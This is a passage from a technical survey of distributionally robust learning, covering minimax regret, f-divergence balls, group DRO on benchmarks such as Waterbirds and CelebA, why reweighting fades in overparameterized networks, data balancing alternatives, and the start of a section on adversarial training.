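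β must be at least the number of groups that really conflict. By the equalisation rule, these groups share the maximal risk at the robust predictor, so no positive λ can separate them. The formal definition requires the condition to hold for every predictor. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, it held near the best predictor, and their algorithms needed significantly fewer examples than the baselines.

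### Rates with a fixed dataset

When the data are already collected, a different calculation applies. Agarwal and Zhang bound the worst-case regret of MRO, trained on n examples, by the best possible worst-case regret plus a term of order

√(σ²d/n) + Bd/n.

Now d stands for the combined complexity of the class and the list of weightings, σ² is the largest average of w² over the list, and B is the largest weight. The paper summarises this bound as B/√n, but the full bound is tighter, because a weight that averages one and never exceeds B has an average square of at most B, so σ² is at most B. For the 56 waterbirds on land, B is about 86. Ignoring complexity, B/√n is 1.24, which is too large to be useful for losses between 0 and 1, while √(B/n) is 0.13, or 1/√56, the usual error for a sample of 56.

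For squared loss and a convex class, they obtain a faster rate. If V is the best possible worst-case regret, the additional term has order

√(V · Bd/n) + Bd/n.

When one predictor is optimal for every group, V is zero and only the B/n term remains. Otherwise the first term shrinks as 1/√n. Agarwal and Zhang write the bound as a constant times V, plus Bd/n, so it falls at the fast rate toward a constant multiple of V rather than V itself. In the coin example V is 0.04, and the learner approaches 0.04 itself at the slow 1/√n rate.

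By contrast, they show that the worst-case risk of DRO can't in general approach its best value faster than 1/√n. Their example has two groups whose means differ by 1, with noise of +1 or −1 in both. If ξ is the average of the learner's errors in estimating the two means, DRO's worst-case risk exceeds its optimum by about |ξ| + ξ². They state that this excess is at least of order √(ln n / n) with probability 1 − 1/n, but their proof only gives an upper bound of that size. The 1/√n rate still holds, because ξ typically has a size of about 1/√n.

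However, the example does not show an advantage of MRO. Both groups have the same noise, so risk and regret differ by 1 and the two methods have the same ideal solution. MRO picks the midpoint of the two estimated means, and its worst-case regret is also |ξ| + ξ² above the optimum. The slow rate comes from the conflict between the groups, which affects both methods.

### Rescaled regret and unequal samples

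With B = 86 for one group, even MRO's guarantee for the original training distribution includes an error of 86d/n under squared loss. The scaled version of MRO avoids this by dividing the regret under each weighting w by a factor c_w. For squared loss, c_w is B_w, the largest value of w. In the general case, it is the root mean square of w on the sample plus B_w/√n. If one predictor is optimal everywhere, the error on each distribution is then proportional to its own B_w, so the error on the training distribution is d/n, about as good as ERM.

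If no predictor is optimal everywhere, the scaling changes the solution even when the risks are estimated exactly. Suppose nine in ten training examples of the coin problem come from the constant group. The factors are 10/9 for the constant group and 10 for the coin group, so a unit of regret on the constant group counts nine times as much as one on the coin group. The rescaled regrets are equal when 3(f − 0.1) = 0.5 − f, which gives f = 0.2, halfway between the plain MRO prediction of 0.3 and the constant group's mean of 0.1. The regrets are then 0.01 for the constant group and 0.09 for the coin group, compared with 0.04 for both under plain MRO.

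Zhang and colleagues use a similar scaling when group i has its own budget of nᵢ examples. Running their basic method until the smallest group is exhausted would waste the rest of the data. Instead they take larger batches from the larger groups and count those groups' regrets more heavily. For smooth risks, the error on group i is then of order

(1/n_min + 1/√nᵢ) · ln m,

where n_min is the size of the smallest group. If that is 56, every group with up to 56² = 3,136 examples has an error of the usual order for its own size.

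This error, too, is relative to the solution of the rescaled problem. With budgets of 56 and 3,136, a unit of regret on the larger group counts about 4.2 times as much as one on the smaller group. The scaling thus protects well-sampled groups from errors in the estimates for small ones, but it also gives the small groups less of the protection that led the learner to choose a minimax method.

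## When a robust objective returns the ordinary classifier

An algorithm can solve the game exactly and still return the same classifier as ERM. In 2018 Hu and colleagues proved that this happens for the zero-one loss when the opponent can reweight individual examples within a divergence ball. Proving the same effect for capped weights takes less algebra.

Let p be a classifier's ordinary error and B the cap. The mistakes then carry at most B · p of the total weight, and never more than all of it. If B · p is at most 1, the opponent reaches the first limit by giving every mistake weight B and spreading the rest evenly over the correct answers. Otherwise it puts all the weight on the mistakes. Hence

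robust error = min(1, B · p).

The right side depends on the classifier only through p, and it never falls as p rises. So for any cap, a classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest robust error.

### Two classifiers and five uncertainty sets

Suppose group 1 makes up 90% of the population and group 2 the other 10%. Classifier A errs on 2% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and classifier B errs on 8% and 10%. Their ordinary errors are 5.8% and 8.2%.

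| Uncertainty set | Robust error of A | Robust error of B | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only | 5.8% | 8.2% | A |
| Weights capped at 5 | 29% | 41% | A |
| χ² ball, radius 0.5 | 22.3% | 27.6% | A |
| KL ball, radius 0.5 | 39.9% | 45.7% | A |
| All mixtures of the two groups | 40% | 10% | B |

About 88% of classifier B's mistakes are in group 1 because that group is so large. An opponent who can select individual examples picks these mistakes and leaves out the group's correct answers. A real change in the group shares can't do this, because it changes the weight of a group's mistakes and correct answers together.

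Raising the cap to 10 lets group 2 make up the whole test population, but the robust errors become 58% and 82%, so A still ranks first. Both numbers are valid upper bounds on the worst-group errors of 40% and 10%, but the bound for B is so loose that the ranking is wrong. With a cap of 20, both classifiers have a robust error of 100%. On Waterbirds, with the cap of 86 that covers the smallest group, every classifier with an ordinary error above 1.2% has a robust error of 100%, including the ERM network with 97.3% average accuracy.

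### Why all divergence balls give the same ranking

Theorem 1 of Hu and colleagues applies to every f-divergence ball with a positive radius. If a classifier has a robust error below 1, another classifier has a higher robust error exactly when it has a higher ordinary error. If the first classifier has a robust error of 1, so does every classifier that makes at least as many mistakes. Both statements also hold for errors on a finite sample.

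Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, give a short proof of the main step. Take any permitted weights. Replace the weights on the mistakes by their average, and do the same for the weights on the correct answers. The total weight on the mistakes stays the same, and the divergence can't rise because the penalty φ is convex. The opponent therefore needs only two different weights, p′/p on mistakes and (1 − p′)/(1 − p) on correct answers, where p′ is the resulting error. The robust error is the largest p′ between p and 1 that satisfies

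p · φ(p′/p) + (1 − p) · φ((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

For a χ² ball, the robust error is p + √(ρp(1 − p)), capped at 1. It rises with p because a slight increase in p, with p′ fixed, moves both weights closer to 1. The divergence then falls below ρ, so the opponent can push the error higher.

The averaging step fails if the uncertainty set requires weights to be constant within each group, because the step would give right and wrong answers in the same group different weights. It also fails if the weights may depend only on the input.

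A developer who chooses the regularisation strength by robust zero-one error will therefore choose the same value as one who uses ordinary error, apart from ties at 1. Hu and colleagues call this outcome too pessimistic. More positively, the theorem also shows that no classifier in the class is more robust against this particular opponent than the one with the lowest ordinary error.

### The same classifier, but more data

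Although the rankings agree, a robust guarantee can require many more examples. For a χ² ball of radius 0.5, a robust error of 10% corresponds to an ordinary error of 1.5%, and a robust error of 1% to an ordinary error of 0.02%. Reducing robust error tenfold therefore requires reducing ordinary error by a factor of about 77.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues work out how many examples are needed for a class of VC dimension d. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes, reaching an ordinary error of ε takes on the order of d/ε examples, while reaching a robust error of ε over a χ² ball of fixed radius ρ takes on the order of d/ε². If every classifier makes mistakes and the learner only wants to come within ε of the best, both problems need about d/ε². A small ordinary error p is easier to estimate from n examples, with a sampling error of about √(p/n), but the robust error magnifies that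 by about √(ρ/p), giving √(ρ/n) whatever the value of p. Zhou and Liu (2023) had earlier proved an upper bound of d/ε⁴. ERM attains the improved rates up to logarithmic factors, so even when the robust problem needs more data, it doesn't need a different training method.

KL balls magnify rare mistakes far more than χ² balls do. At radius 0.5, a classifier that makes one mistake in a million has a robust error of 5.1% under the KL ball and 0.07% under the χ² ball. When the ordinary error rate p is very small, the KL robust error at radius ρ is roughly ρ/log(1/p), which hardly falls as the classifier improves. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave open how many examples a KL guarantee requires, and suggest that the number may not be polynomial in 1/ε.

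### Surrogate losses with unrestricted functions

Since practitioners train on a surrogate loss, Theorem 1 does not settle what robust training returns. Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues addresses this under four assumptions:

- the learner knows the training distribution exactly,
- the predictor may be any function of the input,
- φ is differentiable,
- the surrogate treats all labels alike and is classification-calibrated, meaning that the function with the smallest surrogate risk picks the most likely label at every input.

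Cross-entropy and several other common losses meet the last condition. The robust predictor then picks the most likely label under the *training* distribution at almost every input the opponent gives weight to. Robust predictors may differ at inputs given no weight, but at least one of them picks the most likely label there too. With a KL ball and a bounded loss, the opponent gives some weight to every input, so this exception does not arise.

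The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at some input label 1 has probability 0.7, but the robust predictor predicts 0. The predictor is a best response to the opponent's weights, so label 0 must be more likely after reweighting. Each example with label 0 must then have more than 7/3 times the weight of one with label 1. But the predictor's loss is higher on label 1, so the opponent could raise the loss by moving some weight from label 0 to label 1. This would also make the weights more equal, so the divergence would not rise, and the original weights can't have been the worst ones.

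The theorem concerns only the predicted labels, and the probabilities behind them can change a lot. Suppose there are no inputs and label 1 occurs in 10% of cases. With weights capped at 3, the opponent can raise that share to 30%, the hardest it can reach under log loss. The robust forecast is then 0.3 instead of 0.1. Both forecasts predict label 0, but a doctor who treats every patient with a risk above 20% would treat under the robust forecast and not under the ordinary one.

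With a cap of 5 or more, the opponent can make the two labels equally common, so the robust forecast is 0.5. The same happens with a KL ball of radius 0.5 whenever the rarer label's share is above about 10%. The proof of Theorem 2 does not account for this tie.

### Robust training as ERM with a steeper loss

Theorem 3 drops the assumptions of unlimited data and unrestricted functions. It applies to any model, including deep networks, with a single real-valued output and a differentiable loss. Every stationary point of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss. Hu and colleagues call a loss steeper if its slope equals the original loss's slope multiplied by a factor that never decreases as the original loss rises.

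The opponent's weights supply this factor, because they depend only on each example's loss. In a KL ball they are proportional to exp(loss/λ). For the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)), the score s is positive when the predicted label is correct. If λ turns out to be 1, then exp(loss) = 1 + e^(−s), so robust training has the same stationary points as ERM with the exponential loss e^(−s). We can't choose this equivalent loss in advance, because λ depends on the radius and the solution.

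The exponential loss is also classification-calibrated, so with enough data and a flexible model it leads to the same labels. It differs from the logistic loss mainly in how it treats extreme examples. Under the logistic loss, a mislabelled example with a score of −5 has about twice as much influence on the model as one with a score of zero, while under the exponential loss it has 148 times as much. Hu and colleagues conclude that in classification the steeper loss does more harm than good.

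The theorem does not establish this conclusion for a restricted class, because two calibrated losses can select different classifiers when the class lacks the ideal one. Suppose one predictor has a log loss of 0.1 on 95% of the examples and 3 on the other 5%, which it misclassifies. Another has a loss of 0.5 on every example, because it gives each true label a probability of 0.61. The average losses are 0.245 and 0.5, so ERM selects the first predictor. With weights capped at 5, the robust risks are 0.825 and 0.5, so DRO selects the second, which classifies every example as labelled. Robust training has then lowered the ordinary error if the labels are correct, but if the 5% were mislabelled, it has fitted the annotators' mistakes.

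The negative conclusion does not apply to regression, because the loss at test time is usually the training loss. If the 0-or-1 outcome in the 10% example is predicted under squared error, moving the prediction from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the robust risk from 0.25 to 0.21. Robust training therefore gives the intended protection, although Hu and colleagues warn that outliers can distort the result.

Researchers still train classifiers, including deep networks, by reweighting individual examples. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (2020) applies divergence balls to deep networks because ERM may do badly on images from underrepresented parts of the data. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) uses a KL penalty that is intended to make classifiers robust to misjudgment. Hu and colleagues' results do not rule out gains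 from such methods, but any gain in zero-one error must come from the surrogate loss, the limited class of classifiers or the optimisation, since the robust zero-one objective would rank the classifiers as ERM does.

### Tying the weights within groups

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to the opponent's freedom to give every example its own weight. To address this, they sort the examples into latent groups and require all examples in a group to have the same weight. The opponent can then change only each group's share of the total weight, within a divergence ball. If the ball's radius is large enough, this becomes group DRO over all mixtures of the groups.

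The earlier formula for a small χ² ball also applies to groups. The robust risk is the ordinary risk plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the group risks, with each group weighted by its training share. This standard deviation is 11.4 percentage points for classifier A and 0.6 for classifier B. At ρ = 0.5, the robust errors are 13.9% for A and 8.6% for B, so the group objective selects B, whereas a χ² ball of the same radius over individual examples selected A. Below a radius of about 0.05, the group objective also selects A, because A's lower average error outweighs its greater variation across groups.

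The user has to supply the groups. Hu and colleagues suggest class labels, subcategories such as different types of flu, or the time and place of data collection. They treat the grouping as an assumption about future shifts, which the training data alone can't provide. To choose ρ, they suggest estimating both terms of the formula by cross-validation and deciding how much ordinary error to accept in return for a smaller spread.

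### Results on eight datasets

Hu and colleagues compared ERM, DRO with a ball over individual examples ("ball") and DRO with weights tied within groups ("tied"). They used six datasets from the UCI repository, MNIST's handwritten digits and the 20 Newsgroups posts. All models were linear with cross-entropy, and the radius was 0.5. In eight settings, the groups were the class labels. In the other four, they merged the original classes into broader ones and used the originals as groups. For MNIST, the models classified digits as odd or even, and the ten digits were the groups.

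The table gives zero-one errors in percent for the KL divergence, averaged over 50 random splits. The robust error allows only shifts in the group shares.

| Dataset | Groups | Ordinary: ERM | Ball | Tied | Robust: ERM | Ball | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | classes | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| adult | classes | 15.3 | 15.4 | 18.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 19.1 |
| fourclass | classes | 24.0 | 25.7 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 29.5 |
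| phishing | classes | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups | classes | 28.9 | 30.6 | 34.7 | 44.1 | 45.0 | 40.0 |
| satimage | classes | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | classes | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | classes | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | subcategories | 19.0 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| satimage | subcategories | 36.4 | 44.2 | 40.7 | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
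| letter | subcategories | 17.5 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST | subcategories | 13.3 | 13.7 | 17.3 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

The ball method had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve settings. By Theorem 1, its worst-case zero-one error over the ball can't be lower than ERM's either, so the method didn't improve the robustness it was meant to provide. Tying the weights lowered the robust error over groups in eleven settings, but raised the ordinary error in all except phishing. On adult, it lowered the robust error by 11.3 points and raised the error on the training mix by 3.4 points.

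The ball method did lower the loss it was trained to minimize. On adult, the worst-case log loss over the ball fell from 1.28 to 0.69. Its labels were about as accurate as ERM's, with an ordinary error only 0.1 points higher, but its probabilities were much worse, with an ordinary log loss of 0.65 against 0.33.

The ball method's log losses suggest that its poor errors come from coefficients close to zero, whereas Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may be the cause. In four settings (blood, fourclass, and the subcategories of satimage and letter), the method's ordinary log loss was 0.69, the loss of a model that predicts 50% for every example. A linear model does this when all its coefficients are zero, which is the robust solution once the opponent can reweight the data so that no linear model beats a coin toss. The predicted labels then depend on tiny differences in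 the scores. The error in these four settings had a standard deviation of 2.5 to 5.4 points across splits, compared with at most 0.6 points in the other eight. Theorem 3 does not guarantee accurate labels here, because a steeper loss with this stationary point must in general be flat at a score of zero, and such a loss need not favour the right label.

A χ² ball of the same radius allows less extreme weights, and with it the ball method's ordinary error was within 1.6 points of ERM's in eleven settings. The exception was satimage with subcategories, where the ball method's log loss was again 0.69 and its error was 41.1%, compared with 36.4% for ERM.

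The success of tied weights is less informative, because Hu and colleagues tested them with the same groups, divergence and radius as in training. They did not test a shift that the groups failed to capture, or compare tied weights with giving every group equal weight. Equal weighting would be enough to select classifier B over A, because B's average error would be 9% and A's 21%.

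## When the model fits every training example

Tying the weights within groups stops the opponent from picking out individual mistakes, but reweighting has no effect on a model with zero training loss. Suppose some network in the class has zero loss on every training example. Its training risk is zero under every weighting, and no predictor can do better because losses are never negative. The dual function is therefore zero everywhere, so every weighting is a hardest weighting and forms a saddle point with any network that fits every example. There is no duality gap, even if the class isn't convex, but the game doesn't help the learner choose among these networks. As long as every group has positive weight, ERM and equal weighting have the same minimisers as group DRO, namely all the networks that fit every example.

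The model in the coin example can't fit every training example, because a single number f can't equal both 0 and 1. But if each training outcome came with its own serial number, and the predictor could be any function of that number, the learner could memorise every outcome. Its training risk would then be zero on both groups, while its predictions for new serial numbers could be anything.

### Worst-group accuracy with and without regularisation

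Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem by fine-tuning the image network ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) count 3,498 training images in the largest Waterbirds group, 71,629 in the largest CelebA group and 67,376 sentence pairs in the largest MultiNLI group. These groups are 44 to 62 times as large as the smallest group in the same dataset.

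The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularisation | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, both methods classified at least 99% of every group's training examples correctly. The low test accuracies therefore come from a large generalisation gap on the small groups.

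The strong penalty on squared parameter size was 10,000 times the default for Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default for CelebA. It kept the networks from fitting every training example, and ERM then fitted the smallest groups poorly. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 35.7% even on the training set, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Regularisation helped group DRO because it restored the conflict between groups that the game is meant to resolve. Stopping training after a few passes through the data had a similar effect. In the regularised settings, group DRO's average test accuracy was at most 2.8 points below ERM's. A stronger penalty did not help BERT, so the gain on MultiNLI came from early stopping.

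One result doesn't fit this account. On Waterbirds with standard regularisation, group DRO reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group and ERM only 60.0%, although both classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as performing similarly. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the choice of test images can't explain the difference. The weights may have influenced training to the end, because cross-entropy stays above zero even when every training image is classified correctly. The standard settings also include a small penalty and batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network, and either may preserve some of the weights' effect. But CelebA had the same settings and showed no difference, so neither explanation is complete.

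### An allowance for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy for group DRO on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's generalisation gap to its training risk, and minimise

max over i of [R̂ᵢ(f) + C/√nᵢ],

where R̂ᵢ is the training risk on group i, nᵢ is the number of its training examples and C is a constant to be tuned. With C = 2, the value that worked best on the validation data, the allowance is 0.27 for 56 images and 0.03 for 3,498. The largest group's training loss can then be 0.23 higher than the smallest group's before it counts as the worst. This is Słowik and Bottou's calibrated problem with offsets of −C/√nᵢ.

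The adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 and 0.1 points respectively. Setting C = 4 overcompensated, and the network did worse on the larger groups. The adjustment doesn't replace regularisation. No network can bring the smallest group's term below C/√56, and a network that fits every example reaches that bound, so it also minimises the adjusted objective.

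In the comparison with equal sampling reported earlier, Sagawa and colleagues chose the penalty and the stopping time by worst-group validation accuracy. ERM reached 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA. Equal sampling achieved 24 of the 28 points that group DRO gained over ERM on Waterbirds, and 36 of the 41 on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal sampling failed on MultiNLI because it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little.

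### Why the weights stop mattering

When many networks fit the data, the training procedure determines which one the learner gets. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, the effect had vanished, even when 5% of the training labels were wrong, because the networks fitted the wrong labels too. A penalty on parameter size preserved some of the effect, as did batch normalisation in a residual network, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

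The explanation is simplest for a linear model with squared error and more coefficients than training examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of every input to the coefficients. The weights change the multiples, but the total change is always a linear combination of the inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label. So from the same starting point, all weightings that drive the training loss to zero end at the same model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove this even for weights that change during training, as in group DRO.

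Under the logistic loss, no finite coefficients reach zero loss, so the coefficients keep growing and only their direction settles. Let r be the length of the coefficient vector and m an example's margin, meaning its score per unit of length. Once r·m is large, an example with weight w has a loss of about

w · exp(−r·m) = exp(−(r·m − ln w)).

Giving an example weight w has the same effect as subtracting ln w from its score. A weight of 86 subtracts only 4.5, which matters less as the scores grow. In the limit, the classifier's direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, whose smallest margin is as large as possible. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, analyse this for fixed weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a short argument for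 whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change the max-margin classifier.

For changing weights, Zhai and colleagues also assume linearly independent inputs, a small step size, and weights that converge to positive limits. For squared error, they extend the result to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. At any test input of length at most one, the difference between the outputs of the reweighted and ERM networks shrinks to zero as the width grows. A penalty changes this only if it prevents a good fit. If the training risk still falls below ε, the outputs differ by at most order √ε. With the logistic loss and no penalty, the extension to wide networks fails because the parameters grow without limit.

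These results apply to wide networks trained for a very long time, and the networks people use may be narrower and trained for less time. Byrd and Lipton had to train BERT for more than 100 epochs before its predictions stabilised under extreme weights, while fine-tuning it usually takes three or four. Early stopping works because it ends training before the effect of the weights has faded.

### Losses and data that preserve the effect

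A small example shows how a max-margin classifier can fail on a minority group, and what can prevent this. Suppose 90 training photographs show a bird on its usual background and 10 show a bird on the other background. The bird contributes a feature of size 1 that always points to the right label. The background contributes a feature of size 2 that points to the right label in the 90 photographs and the wrong label in the 10. Each photograph also has a unique detail of size 10, which the classifier can use to memorise that photograph.

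With every training score scaled to 1, the max-margin classifier has a coefficient of 0.33 on the bird and 0.22 on the background. New photographs have none of the memorised details, so their scores depend only on the bird and the background. A new bird on its usual background is classified correctly, with a score of 0.33 + 0.43 = 0.76, but one on the other background is misclassified, with a score of 0.33 − 0.43 = −0.10. No weighting of the 100 examples changes this if training continues long enough. But discarding 80 of the majority photographs reduces the background's coefficient to zero, and both kinds of new photograph then get a correct score of 0.17. Discarding examples removes constraints on the margin, which reweighting can't do. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing group sizes in this way lowers the worst-group error of a max-margin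 classifier when the data have heavy tails.

Changing the loss is an alternative that keeps all the data. Wang and colleagues use a loss that falls like 1/score^α for large scores, instead of exponentially. The weighted loss is then

w/(r·m)^α = 1/(r·m/w^(1/α))^α,

so the weight divides the score by a constant factor, and this factor matters just as much after long training. With α = 1 in the bird example, a minority weight of 9, which balances the groups' total weights, still leaves new minority photographs just on the wrong side. A weight above about 10.5 corrects them, and at 9³ = 729 the classifier labels both kinds of photograph correctly. Wang and colleagues likewise prove that cubing the usual weight works in a problem with two unequal classes, where the max-margin classifier has a test error of at least 1/8. In their network experiments, which included CelebA, their loss raised test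 accuracy by up to 9 points over reweighted cross-entropy.

*Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) instead multiplies the scores inside the loss by different factors for different classes or groups. For linear models, this produces larger margins for minority classes. Adding a constant to the scores has no lasting effect, for the same reason that subtracting ln w has none.

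### Balancing the data instead of playing the game

If the weights that group DRO finds have little lasting effect, a simpler method may work as well. Idrissi and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM and several ways of balancing the data, trying 50 settings per method and dataset with five runs each. They added CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with groups that depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. They chose the settings and the stopping time by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, except in the last column, where they used average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels.

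| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Mean, tuned without group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Classes sampled equally | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Groups sampled equally | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

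Group DRO's higher mean comes entirely from MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, group DRO averages 81.3%, the same as equal sampling and slightly less than cutting the groups to equal size. Cutting left 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and made training about seven times faster.

Settings mattered more than the choice between these methods. Idrissi and colleagues' ERM did 22 points better on Waterbirds and 32 points better on CelebA than the tuned ERM of Sagawa and colleagues, who searched over fewer kinds of setting. Without group labels for tuning, group DRO lost 15 points on average, and cutting the groups to equal size became the best method. So even when a method trains without group labels, its worst-group result can depend on having them for validation.

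Last-layer retraining is a further alternative. The learner trains a network by ERM, keeps the features it has learned, and refits only the final linear layer on data balanced across groups. Jeong, Kahng and Kim, in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, published results for this and 18 other existing methods in 2025, along with their own, called MEDRO. They used eight datasets from SubpopBench, a collection of tests for subpopulation shift. These are some of the worst-group accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

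| Dataset | ERM | CVaR DRO | Group DRO | Reweighting | Last-layer retraining | MEDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 75.5 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 91.0 | 83.8 |
| CelebA | 62.6 | 64.1 | 89.0 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| CivilComments | 63.7 | 68.7 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| MetaShift | 82.6 | 84.6 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| NICO++ | 37.6 | 36.7 | 37.8 | 41.9 | 23.7 | 39.1 |
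| CheXpert | 50.2 | 57.9 | 74.5 | 75.7 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Living17 | 28.2 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 32.6 |
| Mean | 57.6 | 59.9 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 66.2 | 69.5 |

The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the tuning used group labels, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Idrissi and colleagues. Within the table, group DRO on average does much better than ERM but slightly worse than reweighting. MultiNLI is again its best case. CVaR DRO, which reweights individual examples, improves little on ERM. Last-layer retraining does best on Waterbirds but fails on NICO++.

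Group DRO does less well when the test data come from sources absent from training, which its uncertainty set does not cover. Jeong and colleagues list earlier results in which it did worse than ERM on two such datasets. On tissue images, its accuracy was 68.4%, against 70.8% for ERM. On photographs from wildlife cameras, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 23.9%, against 31.0%. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies that include such shifts, which may be why they are more pessimistic about group DRO than the table above suggests.

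### Several experts, and settings learned from validation data

MEDRO gives each of the m groups its own final layer, or expert, on top of shared features. It minimises the sum of the experts' risks on their own groups plus a multiple of the largest risk of any expert on any group. At test time it averages the experts' scores. Jeong and colleagues attribute its gains to the larger uncertainty set, which covers all m² pairs of experts and groups. But the largest risk over all pairs is at least the robust risk of any single expert, and m identical copies of the group DRO solution minimise it. The larger set alone therefore can't improve on group DRO's robust risk. The gains must come from the term for each expert's own group, from the averaging or from the optimisation. Averaging probably explains little, since group DRO with several final layers reached a mean of 67.8%, compared with 67.4%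 for one layer and 69.5% for MEDRO.

The method of Jo and colleagues, which also allows for uncertainty inside each group, performs about as well as group DRO on the original benchmarks. With both methods using group labels for training and tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 90.8% against group DRO's 90.6% on Waterbirds, and 90.4% against 89.3% on CelebA. The gap was wider when the blond men in CelebA's training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. Group DRO fell to 59.8% and their method to 72.1%. Jo and colleagues also corrected the labels of three bird species in Waterbirds, which raised group DRO's accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger change than some of the differences between methods on the uncorrected dataset.

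*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) learns the amount of robustness instead of trying a list of values. It subtracts a penalty of (η/2)·‖q − (1/m, …, 1/m)‖² from the opponent's payoff. At η = 0 this is ordinary group DRO, and a very large η forces equal weights. In the low-noise coin example, η = 0.16 moves the hardest weighting from 0.75 to 0.625 and the prediction from 0.4 to 0.35.

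Shen and colleagues train at two levels. The inner level is the penalised game on the training data, in which the learner controls only the final layer, so the game is convex for the learner and concave for the opponent. The outer level chooses η and the rest of the network to minimise the worst group's loss on validation data. They link the levels by requiring the inner game's duality gap to be zero, and in practice they penalise any remaining gap. One extension learns a radius of uncertainty for each group, and another handles training data that mostly lack group labels.

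The validation loss can remain positive when the training loss is zero, so it can still distinguish between networks that fit the training data equally well. But this method needs more group-labelled validation data than ordinary tuning, because the outer level fits most of the network's parameters to that data. If the validation set has few examples from the rarest group, the network could memorise them too.

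## Adversarial perturbations as a game

Reweighting can't change a model with zero training loss, but an opponent who alters the inputs may still raise its loss. Adversarial training fits the model to slightly changed copies of the training examples. In 2017 Madry and colleagues wrote it as

min over θ of E[max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x̃), y)],

where θ stands for the model's parameters.

### A separate move for every example

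In group DRO the opponent chooses one weight per group, but here it chooses a perturbation for each example after seeing the model. As noted earlier, the expected maximum equals the largest risk over an ∞-Wasserstein ball, so this is still DRO. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) proves this equality under very weak conditions on the loss. It also shows that the worst-case error can be undefined, because some decision regions become too irregular to have a probability when widened by ε, and gives conditions that prevent this.

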